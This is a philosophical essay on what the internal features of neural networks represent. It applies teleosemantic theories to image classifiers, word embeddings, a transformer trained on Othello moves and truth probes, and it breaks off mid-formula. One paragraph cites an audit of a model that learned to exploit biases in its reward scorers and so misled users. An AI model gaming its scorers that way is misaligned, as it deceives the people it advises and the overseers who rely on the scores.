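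Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine whether the signal that makes a frog snap means "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing". If the two always occur together in the frog's habitat, snapping at one is exactly as adaptive as snapping at the other. The usual reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that whether a property was selected for depends on what it caused. A heart's pumping and thumping always occur together, but only the pumping caused hearts to spread. Similarly, we can ask which of two properties that occur together caused a classifier's loss to fall.

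This reply does not settle the case, because both properties played a part in the causal chain and each theory picks out a different step in it. The frog got fed by responding to something small, dark and moving, and the food kept it alive. Similarly, *g* responded to water, which lowered the loss because the image showed a water bird and was labelled as one.

On a consumer-based theory, the meaning of *g* depends on when its use succeeded. The later layers use *g* to choose "water bird", and that answer lowered the loss when there was a water bird, so *g* means "water bird". A producer-based theory instead assigns meaning by what the weights that produce *g* came to respond to. If they are not sensitive to birds, *g* cannot mean "water bird", and "water background" is the better label. Shea's theory probably gives the same answer as the consumer-based theory if the output layer takes *g*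 as a direct input, since the correlation with water birds is then the most direct explanation of the right answers. If a later unit first combined *g* with the bird's shape, "water background" would explain more.

The two labels disagree on images that break the pattern:

| Image on which *g* fires | "Water bird" (consumer) | "Water background" (producer) |
|---|---|---|
| Water bird over water | True | True |
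| Land bird over water | False | True |
| Water bird over land | True | False |
| Land bird over land | False | False |

If the network classifies a land bird over water as a water bird, the error is in *g* on the consumer-based account. On the producer-based account, *g* is correct and the later layers are wrong to treat water as a sign of a water bird. Both accounts are compatible with the same causal story, and on both, the developer should stop the later layers from relying on *g*. But they differ on whether *g* represents water birds or water. A researcher who looks for a water-bird feature by testing what makes features fire would reject *g* because it fires for water.

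The labels also require different evidence. Researchers can find a producer-based content by moving birds onto other backgrounds and seeing what the feature responds to. Finding a consumer-based content requires knowing what training rewarded, which the network's responses to images do not show. Researchers usually label an autoencoder's features from the texts that activate them. This is closer to the producer-based approach, but it omits Neander's requirement that training favoured the response to what the label names.

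The producer-based answer makes errors rare. If the weights behind *g* respond to any large blue area, and lakes in the training images were always blue, then *g*'s content is only "large blue area", and firing at a blue tarpaulin is not an error. Neander can cite frogs with brain damage as cases of error, but a network whose weights are intact always computes what they determine. Most of the unexpected firings that interest researchers would therefore count as correct, which brings back much of the disjunction problem.

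Consumer-based contents have the opposite fault of including too much. Critics object that Millikan's theory implies the content "uninfected food with no crow about", because an infected fly does the frog no good, and neither does a fly with a crow nearby. Conditions that never vary with the signal, such as gravity, are easier to exclude, because Millikan restricts content to things that Normally vary along with the representation. Paul Pietroski added another example by imagining creatures called kimu. They like the sight of red, which draws them up a hill each morning, away from predators in the valley. Millikan's theory implies that the state caused by seeing red means that there are fewer predators in that direction, even if a kimu has never seen a predator and would join a group of them holding a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and argues that we have to distinguish what a state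 represents from what causes it.

Bergman proposes that we stop looking for a single answer. He thinks a theory can correctly describe what a state means by assigning it several candidate contents. The candidates are still limited, so *g* might mean "water bird" or "water background" but not something unrelated, such as "Tuesday". On this view, the first row of the table is definitely right, the last is definitely wrong, and the middle two are undecided. This seems a fair description if training never separated the two properties, but it would be an evasion if further evidence could decide the matter. If 50 of the 1,000 images had shown birds over the wrong background, the average first change would have been 0.5η for *w*ₛ and 0.45η for *w*_g. Training would then have included cases in which relying on the background led to errors.

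### The same weights without the history

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman behaves as Davidson does, but neither evolution nor learning shaped its brain states. Etiological theories seem to imply that these states have no content.

Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a trained language model. With 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is one in 2 to the power of 128 billion. Unlike an ordinary copy, whose weights result from the original's training, this network would have no connection with any training. Yet every probe, intervention and search for an algorithm would give the same results on it as on the trained model. If content depends on history, then no test on the weights alone could reveal whether a network's features have content. Researchers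 face a milder form of this problem when a developer releases a model's weights but not its training data, because they know that the model was trained but not exactly what the training rewarded.

According to the blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Papineau compares teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H₂O. The theory describes what representation is in the actual world, so an imaginary duplicate doesn't refute it, just as an imaginary liquid that behaves like water doesn't refute the claim that water is H₂O. The post distinguishes historical from structural optimisation. The accidental network is not historically optimised, because no process shaped it, but it is structurally optimised, because we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as though a process had shaped it. If structural optimisation is enough for content, the duplicate's states have content, but so does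 a chance arrangement of gas particles that spells "1+1=2". A reader of the post replies that the gas has no producer and no consumer, whereas Swampman has both, but concedes that without a history it may be unclear which consumer counts.

Shea defends the historical condition by arguing that the duplicate needs a history before anything it does can count as an error. Suppose an earthquake in a workshop accidentally assembles the machine that moves to *T*, and a random event then sends it to another place, *T*′. Nothing about the machine determines whether it has failed to reach *T* or succeeded in reaching *T*′. Once it has recharged at *T* a few times and kept running as a result, there is a reason to call going to *T*′ a failure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on Shea to make a similar point about Swampman, whose states can gain content once it learns from feedback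 and develops stable patterns of success and failure.

Most deployed language models do not change their weights as people use them, so the accidental network could answer questions for years without gaining content in this way. If someone resumed training it on ordinary text, the loss would begin to hold its weights in place, just as it holds *w* near 2.2, and its features would acquire functions with almost no change in the weights. It is odd that so much depends on so small a change, but the oddity matters less if we separate two explanations. The network chooses a verb in the same way with or without a history of training, but only that history can explain why it has a feature so well suited to choosing verbs.

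People could also use the accidental network to correct grammar. If it then wrote "are" after "The key next to the cabinets", its users would call that a mistake without needing to know where the weights came from.

### Functions from what people use a system for

Iwan Williams bases a rival theory on this kind of standard. He presented it on 2 July 2026 at the conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, in a talk titled *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (ESPP, 2026). He argues that AI systems are artefacts, so their functions may depend on human intentions rather than on their training history. On his account, a system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded only predicting the next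 word.

It is not obvious how intentions could give a function to a feature that nobody knows about. According to Williams, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. Williams replies that the intention only has to be about the whole system. On this view, a component has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

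Williams's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures. He holds that forming them was nevertheless the minerals' function, because that is how the minerals contributed to the Romans' purpose for the concrete. The example is persuasive, but as it stands it doesn't count against etiological theories. Roman builders presumably kept using mixtures that lasted, so the minerals also have a history of success. The first batch poured into the sea would be a better test, because its minerals had no such history. Only Williams's theory gives them a function, which seems right.

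Williams sets three requirements for a theory of representational functions in AI:

- **Normativity.** A component that fails to make its contribution should count as malfunctioning, and not just as having a different causal role.
- **Misrepresentation.** A component with the function of carrying information about something should misrepresent when it fails to do so.
- **Explanatory relevance.** The functions should suit the purposes for which researchers attribute contents, such as predicting failures and building models that serve people better.

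He accepts that etiological functions meet the first two but argues that only deployment functions meet the third. Interpretability researchers mostly want to know how a component helps or hinders a model at the tasks people now use it for, and this may differ from what training stabilised.

Shea also counts intentional design as a source of task functions, but he sets it aside because it cannot explain where content comes from in the first place. An account of human thought that appealed to designers' intentions would be circular. The objection has less force against Williams, since people's intentions can have content for independent reasons. But his theory does imply that a network's features have content only because people's intentions do.

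A more serious difficulty is that a feature's content can change with its user. Suppose a conservation group uses the bird classifier to count water birds, and a mapping company uses the same weights to find photographs taken near water. Both give it a picture of a land bird over a lake, and *g* fires. The feature misrepresents the picture for the conservation group but represents it correctly for the company, although the computation is identical. Williams could accept that contents are relative to a deployment, much as Harding makes use relative to a task. Researchers would then have to name the deployment whenever they label a feature. A general-purpose chatbot has many users, some with conflicting aims, and it is hard to see whose aims would determine what a feature represents.

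Malfunction is also a problem. If a component has the function of doing F because it contributes by doing F, then it seems to lose that function when it stops contributing. Wright's formula has the same weakness. Williams speaks of a component's "characteristic" contribution, which suggests that the standard is what the component usually does or used to do. That answer works for a feature that helps on most inputs and fails on a few. But a feature that has never yet helped, as when a company moves a model to a task where the feature always misleads it, has made no contribution that could give it a function.

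Williams's theory does worst with features that serve purposes nobody intended. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues audited a model that had learned to exploit biases in the systems that scored its answers. Suppose one of the model's features tracks which answers a biased scorer rates highly, and people deploy the model to give honest advice. The feature contributes nothing to honest advice, so it has no deployment function, and on Williams's theory it would not represent which answers the scorer rates highly. On an etiological theory it could, because training strengthened the feature for carrying that information. To explain why the model misleads its users, researchers would need to attribute exactly this content to the feature.

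## Whether a language model's features are about text or the world

Suppose a feature in a language model is active whenever a text mentions Paris. It correlates with the word "Paris", with words that tend to appear nearby, such as "France" and "Seine", and with the city itself, because what Paris is like affects what people write about it. Researchers might label the feature "Paris" without saying which of these they mean. The difference matters when many texts make the same false claim about the city and the model repeats it, because the model's features may then describe the texts correctly but the city incorrectly.

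According to etiological theories, what a feature represents depends on what training rewarded, and pre-training rewards only the prediction of text. If the text stays the same, no other fact about Paris can change the loss, and therefore the weights. A frog also receives only light from a fly, but it goes hungry if it snaps at a pellet instead, so the difference between flies and pellets affected which frogs survived. Pre-training has no counterpart to hunger, because predicting a false sentence in the text lowers a model's loss just as predicting a true one does.

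In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands exchange telegraph messages, and a very intelligent octopus listens in on the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, then breaks the cable and starts replying in one person's place. Its messages about coconuts may look sensible, but Bender and Koller think it has no way of connecting them to coconuts.

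The training objective alone doesn't prove that a language model's features are only about text. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a "redescription fallacy": inferring that a model does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that pre-training minimised its prediction error. This inference treats what shaped a system as a full account of what the system does, and it leaves out later training with other aims.

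What a language model's features are about is also a separate question from what the model as a whole is a model of. Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, defends the view that it models the texts it learned from. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that its makers construct. Either could be right even if one of the model's features is about Paris, just as a model of newspaper weather reports might contain a variable for rain.

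### Word vectors as descriptions of contexts

*Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (Mallory, 2026) applies a consumer-based theory to word2vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013. Word2vec is an algorithm that produces embeddings, vectors that stand for words. In a talk at Umeå University, Mallory treated it as a relatively simple place to start because it has no attention heads or fine-tuning.

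Word2vec learns by predicting words from their neighbours or neighbours from words. *The Geometry of Culture* (2018) gives the example of "doctor" and "lawyer", which get similar vectors if both occur near "work" or "job", even if they never occur together. As *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (2021) notes, each word has two vectors, one as a target and one as a context. If *v* is the target vector of a word *w*, and *u*_c is the context vector of a possible neighbour *c*, the basic version gives that neighbour the probability

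p(*c*|*w*) = exp(*u*_c·*v*) / Σ exp(*u*_c′·*v*)

where the sum runs over all possible neighbours *c*′. Training adjusts the vectors to give the actual neighbours a higher probability.

Suppose "Paris" has only two possible neighbours, "France" and "Poland", whose context vectors are the single numbers +1 and −1. If the vector for "Paris" is a number *x*, the probability of "France" is σ(2*x*), with σ as in the last section. If "France" makes up 90% of the neighbours of "Paris", training moves that probability to 0.9, so *x* settles at ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.1. Training on fiction that puts Paris in Poland 90% of the time would instead move *x* to about −1.1, which would predict the fiction as well as 1.1 predicts the original text.

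Here the consumer is the part of the algorithm that turns *x* into probabilities. The consumer succeeds when "Paris" occurs near the words to which it gives a high probability, and the city's location makes no further difference. On a consumer-based theory, *x* therefore describes the contexts in which the word occurs. *x* is also directive, because it makes the consumer favour certain neighbouring words.

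Millikan calls a state that both describes and directs a pushmi-pullyu representation. For example, a vervet monkey's eagle call plausibly means both that there is an eagle and that the other monkeys should look up. Mallory argues that word embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations, and that they describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. The directive half may not tell us much about embeddings in particular. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if the core claims of teleosemantics hold and simple representations are pushmi-pullyu states, then all representations are.

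Mallory adds that changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in what the embeddings describe. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". On Mallory's account, the step from "king" to "queen" would correspond to a change in the words' contexts, such as more occurrences of "she" nearby, though people often take the result as a sign that the model has grasped something about royalty and gender.

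One could test the account by retraining word2vec on altered text while the facts stay the same, but the algorithm guarantees that the vectors will change with the text. The outcome is less obvious for a transformer. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses how next-token training arranges word vectors, and derives them from a matrix whose row for each word depends on the contexts in which that word appears. In a small dataset, words for animals and plants ended up on opposite sides of the space, although nobody had supplied the two categories. This result fits the view that the vectors represent contexts, but animals and plants also differ in fact, so it doesn't rule out that the vectors represent the world.

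We can't simply extend Mallory's conclusion to a feature in the middle of a language model. Mallory distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. Also, the consumers of a middle-layer feature are later layers, which may use it for something other than listing likely neighbours.

### Fine-tuning on what people believe

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives a similar answer for language models in general. It accepts the teleosemantic account of representation and argues that current models have trouble meeting the account's condition about selection history. It concludes that a pre-trained model's activation vectors and features represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in people's judgements of the model's answers.

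The mathematics of fine-tuning shows why someone might think a model's features represent people's beliefs rather than the world. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a reward *r*. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(*r*_A − *r*_B). Suppose raters compare two answers to the question of what the capital of Australia is. If 80% prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney", the difference in reward settles at ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If only 40% do, it settles at about −0.41, and fine-tuning pushes the model towards "Sydney". The fact that Canberra is the capital affects the reward only through what the raters think.

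But raters who look up the answer prefer "Canberra" because it is the capital, so the fact also helps to explain why fine-tuning strengthened the features behind that answer. As with the frog, several links in one causal chain could each be the content. There is a good reason to accept the paper's choice of belief, since the reward follows raters' beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. That reason doesn't apply when nobody judges the answers. If a program runs the model's code and gives a reward only when the code works, the reward depends on what the code does.

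The paper argues that a system can have abilities that matter in the world, including understanding, without having states that are about the world, so it doesn't conclude that language models are incompetent.

### The case for content about the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue from similar premises that models trained only on text can have states about the world. Their title adapts the name of Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem from 1990. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese, so that every symbol leads only to more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a model's vectors could be about anything besides other vectors. Connecting a model's vector for "dog" to a vector for pictures of dogs would not be enough, because we would still have to explain what connects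 either vector to dogs.

They propose two conditions for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, even if only through a long causal chain, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. On the first condition, they point out that people rely on long chains too. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because others have told us about it. A language model could be one more link in such a chain.

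Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, doubts that words track things closely enough, since people often write about what is absent, past, false or fictional. This is an obstacle if a feature is supposed to indicate that a coconut is present. It matters less for lasting facts, because thousands of sentences about coconuts are good evidence of what coconuts are like, even though any one of them is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby.

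For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. In a 2025 revision, they describe a simple case in which judges rank a model's answers only by how truthful they are, and an algorithm then makes the preferred answers more likely. In their view, internal states survive this process because they carry information about the world.

Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether a model has content, since pre-training is what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressive output and meaningful states are different things. Their answer seems right, since on their theory even very simple animals can have meaningful states.

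The ICML paper poses a harder question for them. Their example assumes that judges rank answers by truth, but judges can only rank answers by what they believe. To investigate, researchers could find topics on which typical raters share a mistake, fine-tune a model on those raters' preferences about other topics, and then ask it about the original topics. Fine-tuning would have strengthened something that tracks what raters believe if the mistaken answers became more likely, or something closer to the truth if the correct ones did. Researchers would also need interventions to find out which features caused the change. The experiment has to vary the training because an etiological theory can give different contents to networks with identical weights, as with the accidental network. Neither side's argument rests on such a test.

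Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can sometimes be enough to make a model's features about the world. The same situation can be described in many ways. If a body of text expresses each of 1,000 facts in 100 ways, a model could store all 100,000 sentences, or it could store the 1,000 facts and a general way of putting them into words. The second strategy takes far fewer parameters, so training should favour states that track the situations the text describes.

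However, the text may reflect what writers believe rather than how the world is. A state that tracks which city writers believe is the capital would compress sentences about capitals at least as well as one that tracks the actual capital. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the argument to work only in limited domains, and they find it most plausible for games such as Othello, where the legal moves depend on the board itself rather than on anyone's beliefs about it. To test the argument beyond games, researchers could simulate a small world, train a model on reports from narrators with known false beliefs, and intervene on the model's internal states to see whether they track the world or the narrators' beliefs.

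Their account implies that a model doesn't need a camera or a robot body to have content about the world, and that adding one isn't enough to provide it, since a new input doesn't change what training selected. They see more promise in recent systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects perception and action with success. They also say that a model's contents may not match human concepts at all. The feature we label "Paris" might then track something useful for prediction that is neither the city nor anything we would recognise as the context of its name.

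### Relations among features

So far we have considered one feature at a time. On a map, the distances between dots match the distances between cities, even though a single dot need not look like the city it stands for. Philosophers call this kind of match a structural correspondence. If the relations between a model's features match the relations between things in the world, that might make the features about the world even though the model has only seen text.

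Researchers have found many candidates for features about the world. Williams describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that BERT and two other models produce for colour words with a standard three-dimensional colour space. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant.

However, correspondences are easy to invent. In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley assigns heights of 12, 44 and 5 centimetres to temperatures of 0, 1 and 2 degrees. If we define a new ordering of heights in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5, the heights mirror the temperatures. Maley avoids such cases by requiring magnitudes that already have their own order, like the heights of the liquid in a thermometer.

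Maley thinks maps and thermometers represent in the same way, and that structural and analogue representation are therefore one kind. Both depend on a homomorphism, a function from one set to another that preserves a relation. Unlike an isomorphism, a homomorphism can send several items to one, so a thermometer whose column moves in steps of a centimetre can show many temperatures at the same height.

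Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, accepts the point about homomorphisms, which allows two different vehicles to stand for the same thing, but keeps analogue and structural representation apart. Analogue representation only requires the vehicles to mirror what they represent, while structural representation also requires the system to compute over the relations between the vehicles. Shea likewise distinguishes organised representations, such as similar firing rates for similar numbers, from structural ones, although organisation can help a system to add. The disagreement with Maley is partly about where to draw a line, because Maley sets aside the question of what makes anything a representation.

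Mallory's main example of such a computation is the attention head. A head turns the activation at one position into a query and the activation at another into a key, and the product of the two determines how much information moves between them. Suppose the activation for a city at longitude θ is (cos θ, sin θ), and the head uses it unchanged as both query and key. The product for two cities is then the cosine of the difference between their longitudes. This is 0.95 for Paris and Warsaw, which are about 19 degrees apart, and −0.41 for Paris and Beijing, which are about 114 degrees apart. The head therefore moves more information to the position for Paris from Warsaw than from Beijing.

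In this example, a relation between activations mirrors a relation between places, and the head uses that relation in its computation. Mallory contrasts this with recurrent networks, which compress earlier input into a single vector. Mallory thinks these networks have no operation for computing relations between embeddings, but that may be too strict, because layers of ordinary neurons can approximate multiplication.

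An intervention could show whether a model depends on the comparison. If researchers rotated all the keys in the example 90 degrees clockwise, the product for Paris and Warsaw would fall to 0.32 and the product for Paris and Beijing would rise to 0.91. The activations that feed the head would not change, so a linear probe would still recover every city's longitude from them. If the model then treated Beijing as the closer city, it must have been using the comparison.

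In work that Williams discusses, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick came close to such a test in 2024, though for addition rather than attention. They found that a model answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland because certain layers add a particular vector to the activation. When they added the same vector on prompts about other countries, the model often produced or favoured the right capital, such as Beijing for China, but in 37% of cases the vector had no effect. The later layers evidently respond to this change in the activation, but the change could correspond to the relation between countries and capitals or to a pattern in how their names occur together.

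### Capitals and common word pairs

Williams proposes a test for this last ambiguity. A model's activations may correspond to the world only as a side effect of mirroring the statistics of language, which themselves mirror the world. The words "turquoise" and "navy", for example, may have similar activations because they occur in similar texts. A correspondence counts as representation only if it helps explain why the system succeeds at its tasks, so applying the test requires knowing what counts as success.

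Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone noticed. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital, but it would have predicted the most likely next word. Williams judges success by what training stabilised, so a model with only pre-training succeeds when it predicts a probable next word. Fine-tuning on human ratings can add the task of giving true answers.

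A pre-trained model could still have features about the world. It might compute a country's real capital as an intermediate step and then adjust its answer to suit a writer who is bad at geography. To test this, Williams proposes changing a layer's activations in two ways. One change would make the relations among the activations more closely match those between countries and their real capitals. The other would make them more closely match how often the names occur together in text. The two changes should differ for countries such as Australia and Nigeria, whose names probably occur more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals. If the first change improved the model's predictions of text more than the second, that would be evidence that the model relies on the real relation.

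This is the most direct test anyone has proposed, and its result could count against either side. But even if the result favored the real capitals, the features might still match what well-informed writers say the capitals are, since that is almost always correct. Ruling this out would require cases like Kraków, in which informed writers are wrong and the model could get the right answer some other way.

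Chen and colleagues carried out part of such a test in 2023. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed the activations for city names towards or away from the values the probes associated with the cities' true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, and pushing them closer helped slightly. Williams points out two gaps. Chen and colleagues scored the answers for truth, although neither model was trained on human ratings, and they didn't compare the effect with that of changing how well the activations matched word statistics.

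The first gap depends on where success conditions come from. In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Williams bases them on what people use a system for, so truth could be the right standard if people use a pre-trained model to look up which country a city is in. The second gap remains on either view, because cities close together on the map probably tend to occur in similar texts.

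## Two published claims judged by each account

Coelho Mollo and Millière think pre-training alone is most likely to give a model content about the world when the text records a game. The best-studied example is a transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves. Researchers say this model represents the board. Researchers have also said that a direction in the activations of large language models represents truth. Both claims rest on probes and interventions, but how much that evidence supports depends on the account of content used to judge it.

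### A board recovered from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as F5, D6 and C3, and the data included no description of the board, the colours or the rules. After training, the model's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before.

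They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates no lower than 20.4% on the trained model and 26.7% on a model with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7% in the trained model's seventh layer, but never below 25% in the random-weight model.

Goldstein and Levinstein use this result to argue that the model meets the informational condition on representation. They also raise a common doubt about powerful probes, that the probe itself might have worked out the board from a list of moves it recovered. The comparison with random weights partly answers this doubt, because the same kind of probe failed on an untrained network, which also preserves the moves.

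To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time. For example, if E6 held a white disc, they shifted the activation at the last move until the probe classified the disc as black, then repeated the shift in the layers that followed. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting legal moves that were left out and illegal moves that were included. Over 1,000 positions there were 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the error rates were 0.06 and 2.59.

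Activations for unreachable boards are probably divergent, so a hidden pathway could in principle explain the effect. That seems unlikely here, because the edits changed the predictions as the rules of Othello require, and a hidden pathway would hardly do that by accident in a thousand cases.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear code in the same model by labelling each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from 90.9% in the earliest layer to 99.6% near the end. With the labels "black" and "white", accuracy never exceeded 75%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures for the new labels and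 finds that a linear probe works even on a model with one layer.

Let *m* be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let *q* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when *mq* is +1. A linear probe can read *m* if the activation stores it along one direction, but it can't read colour, which depends on whether *m* and *q* match, just as it couldn't read a subject's number from whether two coordinates matched.

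On a purely informational account, the new labels change nothing. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert ownership into colour, so the activations carry information about both. The two sets of labels differ only in how much of that information a linear probe can use.

Nanda and colleagues warn researchers against projecting their preconceptions onto a model, and suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. They imagine a network that computes gravity, in which one neuron's activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One person could call this a non-linear representation of distance, and another could call it a linear representation of distance squared.

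Researchers proposed two sets of labels for the Othello model, colour and ownership, and the way the network computes its moves favours ownership. Whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's and which are the opponent's, so the later layers need ownership but not colour. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. Adding a single vector to each layer is enough to change a chosen square from "yours" to "mine", with 0.10 errors per position afterwards.

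The second set may not be quite right either. Nanda and colleagues counted black discs as "mine" at odd-numbered moves and white discs at even-numbered ones. A player who has no legal move must pass, but the move lists don't record passes because the model's vocabulary contains only squares. After one pass, black has the even-numbered moves, so "belongs to the player about to move" and "is black at an odd-numbered move or white at an even-numbered one" pick out different discs. If the model went only by odd and even, it would then start predicting moves that are legal only for the wrong player. Games with passes could therefore show which content fits better.

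The label "empty" also has an alternative, "not yet in the list". Outside the four centre squares, a square is empty exactly when its name has not yet appeared in the list of moves, because discs change colour but never leave the board. Nanda and colleagues found that heads in the first layer record which moves have occurred, using a direction nearly opposite to the one for "empty" (average cosine −0.86). A producer-based theory would therefore support "not yet in the list". A consumer-based theory would support "free to play on", because a square's being free is what makes the later layers' use of the direction succeed. Pushing a square towards "empty" gave the right legal moves for the altered board, with 0.02 errors per position, but this result fits either reading.

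### Many local rules

Later work suggests that the model works in a more piecemeal way than keeping a board and applying the rules of Othello to it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that Lin and colleagues had found a year earlier. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is right when the move has captured the row. But if all three discs belong to the other player and E4 is empty, nothing changes colour and the neuron pushes the wrong way. The model then gets the squares right only if other neurons outweigh this one.

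Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting small decision trees that predict a neuron's activation from the state of the squares and the last move. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. To test one pattern of discs that makes a square legal, they silenced the neurons whose trees responded to it. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, this cut the square's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. The neurons are therefore fairly specific to their pattern, although other mechanisms usually make up for their loss.

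This counts against the idea that the model has a general grasp of the rules, but not against the claim about squares. Many of these neurons respond to combinations of "mine", "yours" and "empty", so they are plausible consumers of the states the probes found. The remaining neurons in the layer may do something that small trees can't describe.

A representation of the board should also not depend on how the position arose. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises a test of this by Vafa and colleagues. A model trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. The model trained on random games did not have this problem.

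Li and colleagues had trained both versions. The championship data contained about 140,000 games, and even the best non-linear probe on that model misclassified 9.4% of squares. The claim that a transformer trained on Othello represents the board is therefore doubtful for the championship data but well supported for the other training set, even though the architecture is the same. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral and Llama 2, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

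### Whether the model can be wrong about a square

The best place to look for mistakes is late in the game. Cao and colleagues found that the model gives more probability to illegal moves as a game goes on, up to 7.1% at move 58. Nanda and colleagues found that the probes' readings of the board also get worse towards the end. But from about move 30, the model often settles on the legal moves before the layer where the board is first fully correct. It may have simpler ways of finding legal moves once most squares are full. Edits to squares late in the game still left only 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit, so the model still makes some use of the board.

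A wrong reading late in a game may therefore mean that the model misrepresents the square or that it no longer depends on that square. Harding's test could distinguish the two. Researchers would collect positions in which the probe misreads a square and the model favours an illegal move, edit the activation towards the square's true label, and check whether the illegal move becomes less likely. If it does, the activation misrepresented the square. Most of the published edits instead changed a true board to a false one.

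When Li and colleagues changed a square in the fifth layer only, the next layer changed it back, and the edit lasted only if they repeated it. Geiger and colleagues suggested that we might call a state an error if a larger system tends to correct it, and the network does tend to correct this kind of change. But it probably restores whatever it computes from the moves, so if that computation is mistaken, there may be nothing to correct it.

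An account based on training takes its standard of error from the training itself, so no researcher has to supply one. Training rewarded the model for giving probability to the moves actually played, all of which were legal. Reading a disc as "yours" helps the model predict those moves when the disc belongs to the opponent. If the model reads its own player's disc as "yours" and then favours an illegal move, the reading is an error by the standard that shaped it. The broader content "yours, or mine in certain crowded endgames" would match the activations better, but it would not explain why training kept the direction.

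It is harder to say whether these contents are about a board at all. Goldstein and Levinstein caution that the rules of Othello are in effect a language in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. The moves determine the board, so no accurate game record can separate "D5 is mine" from "the moves so far put D5 in the class of squares we call mine". Records with copying errors could, because the players would have continued from the real board rather than the one the record implies. A model trained on many such records would predict better if it revised its reading of a square when later moves made no sense. I know of no reason to expect the present models to do this, since their training never required it.

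### Directions for truth

The second claim has more known failures. Burns and colleagues in 2022, and Azaria and Mitchell in 2023, built probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. Probes that did well on simple statements could do badly when a "not" was added.

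Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth*, reported directions that separate simple true statements from false ones, and used interventions to show that the directions affect what a model does. Bürger and colleagues (2024) then offered an explanation of the trouble with negation. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They describe an activation as roughly

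*h* ≈ *c* + *t* **g** + *tp* **k**

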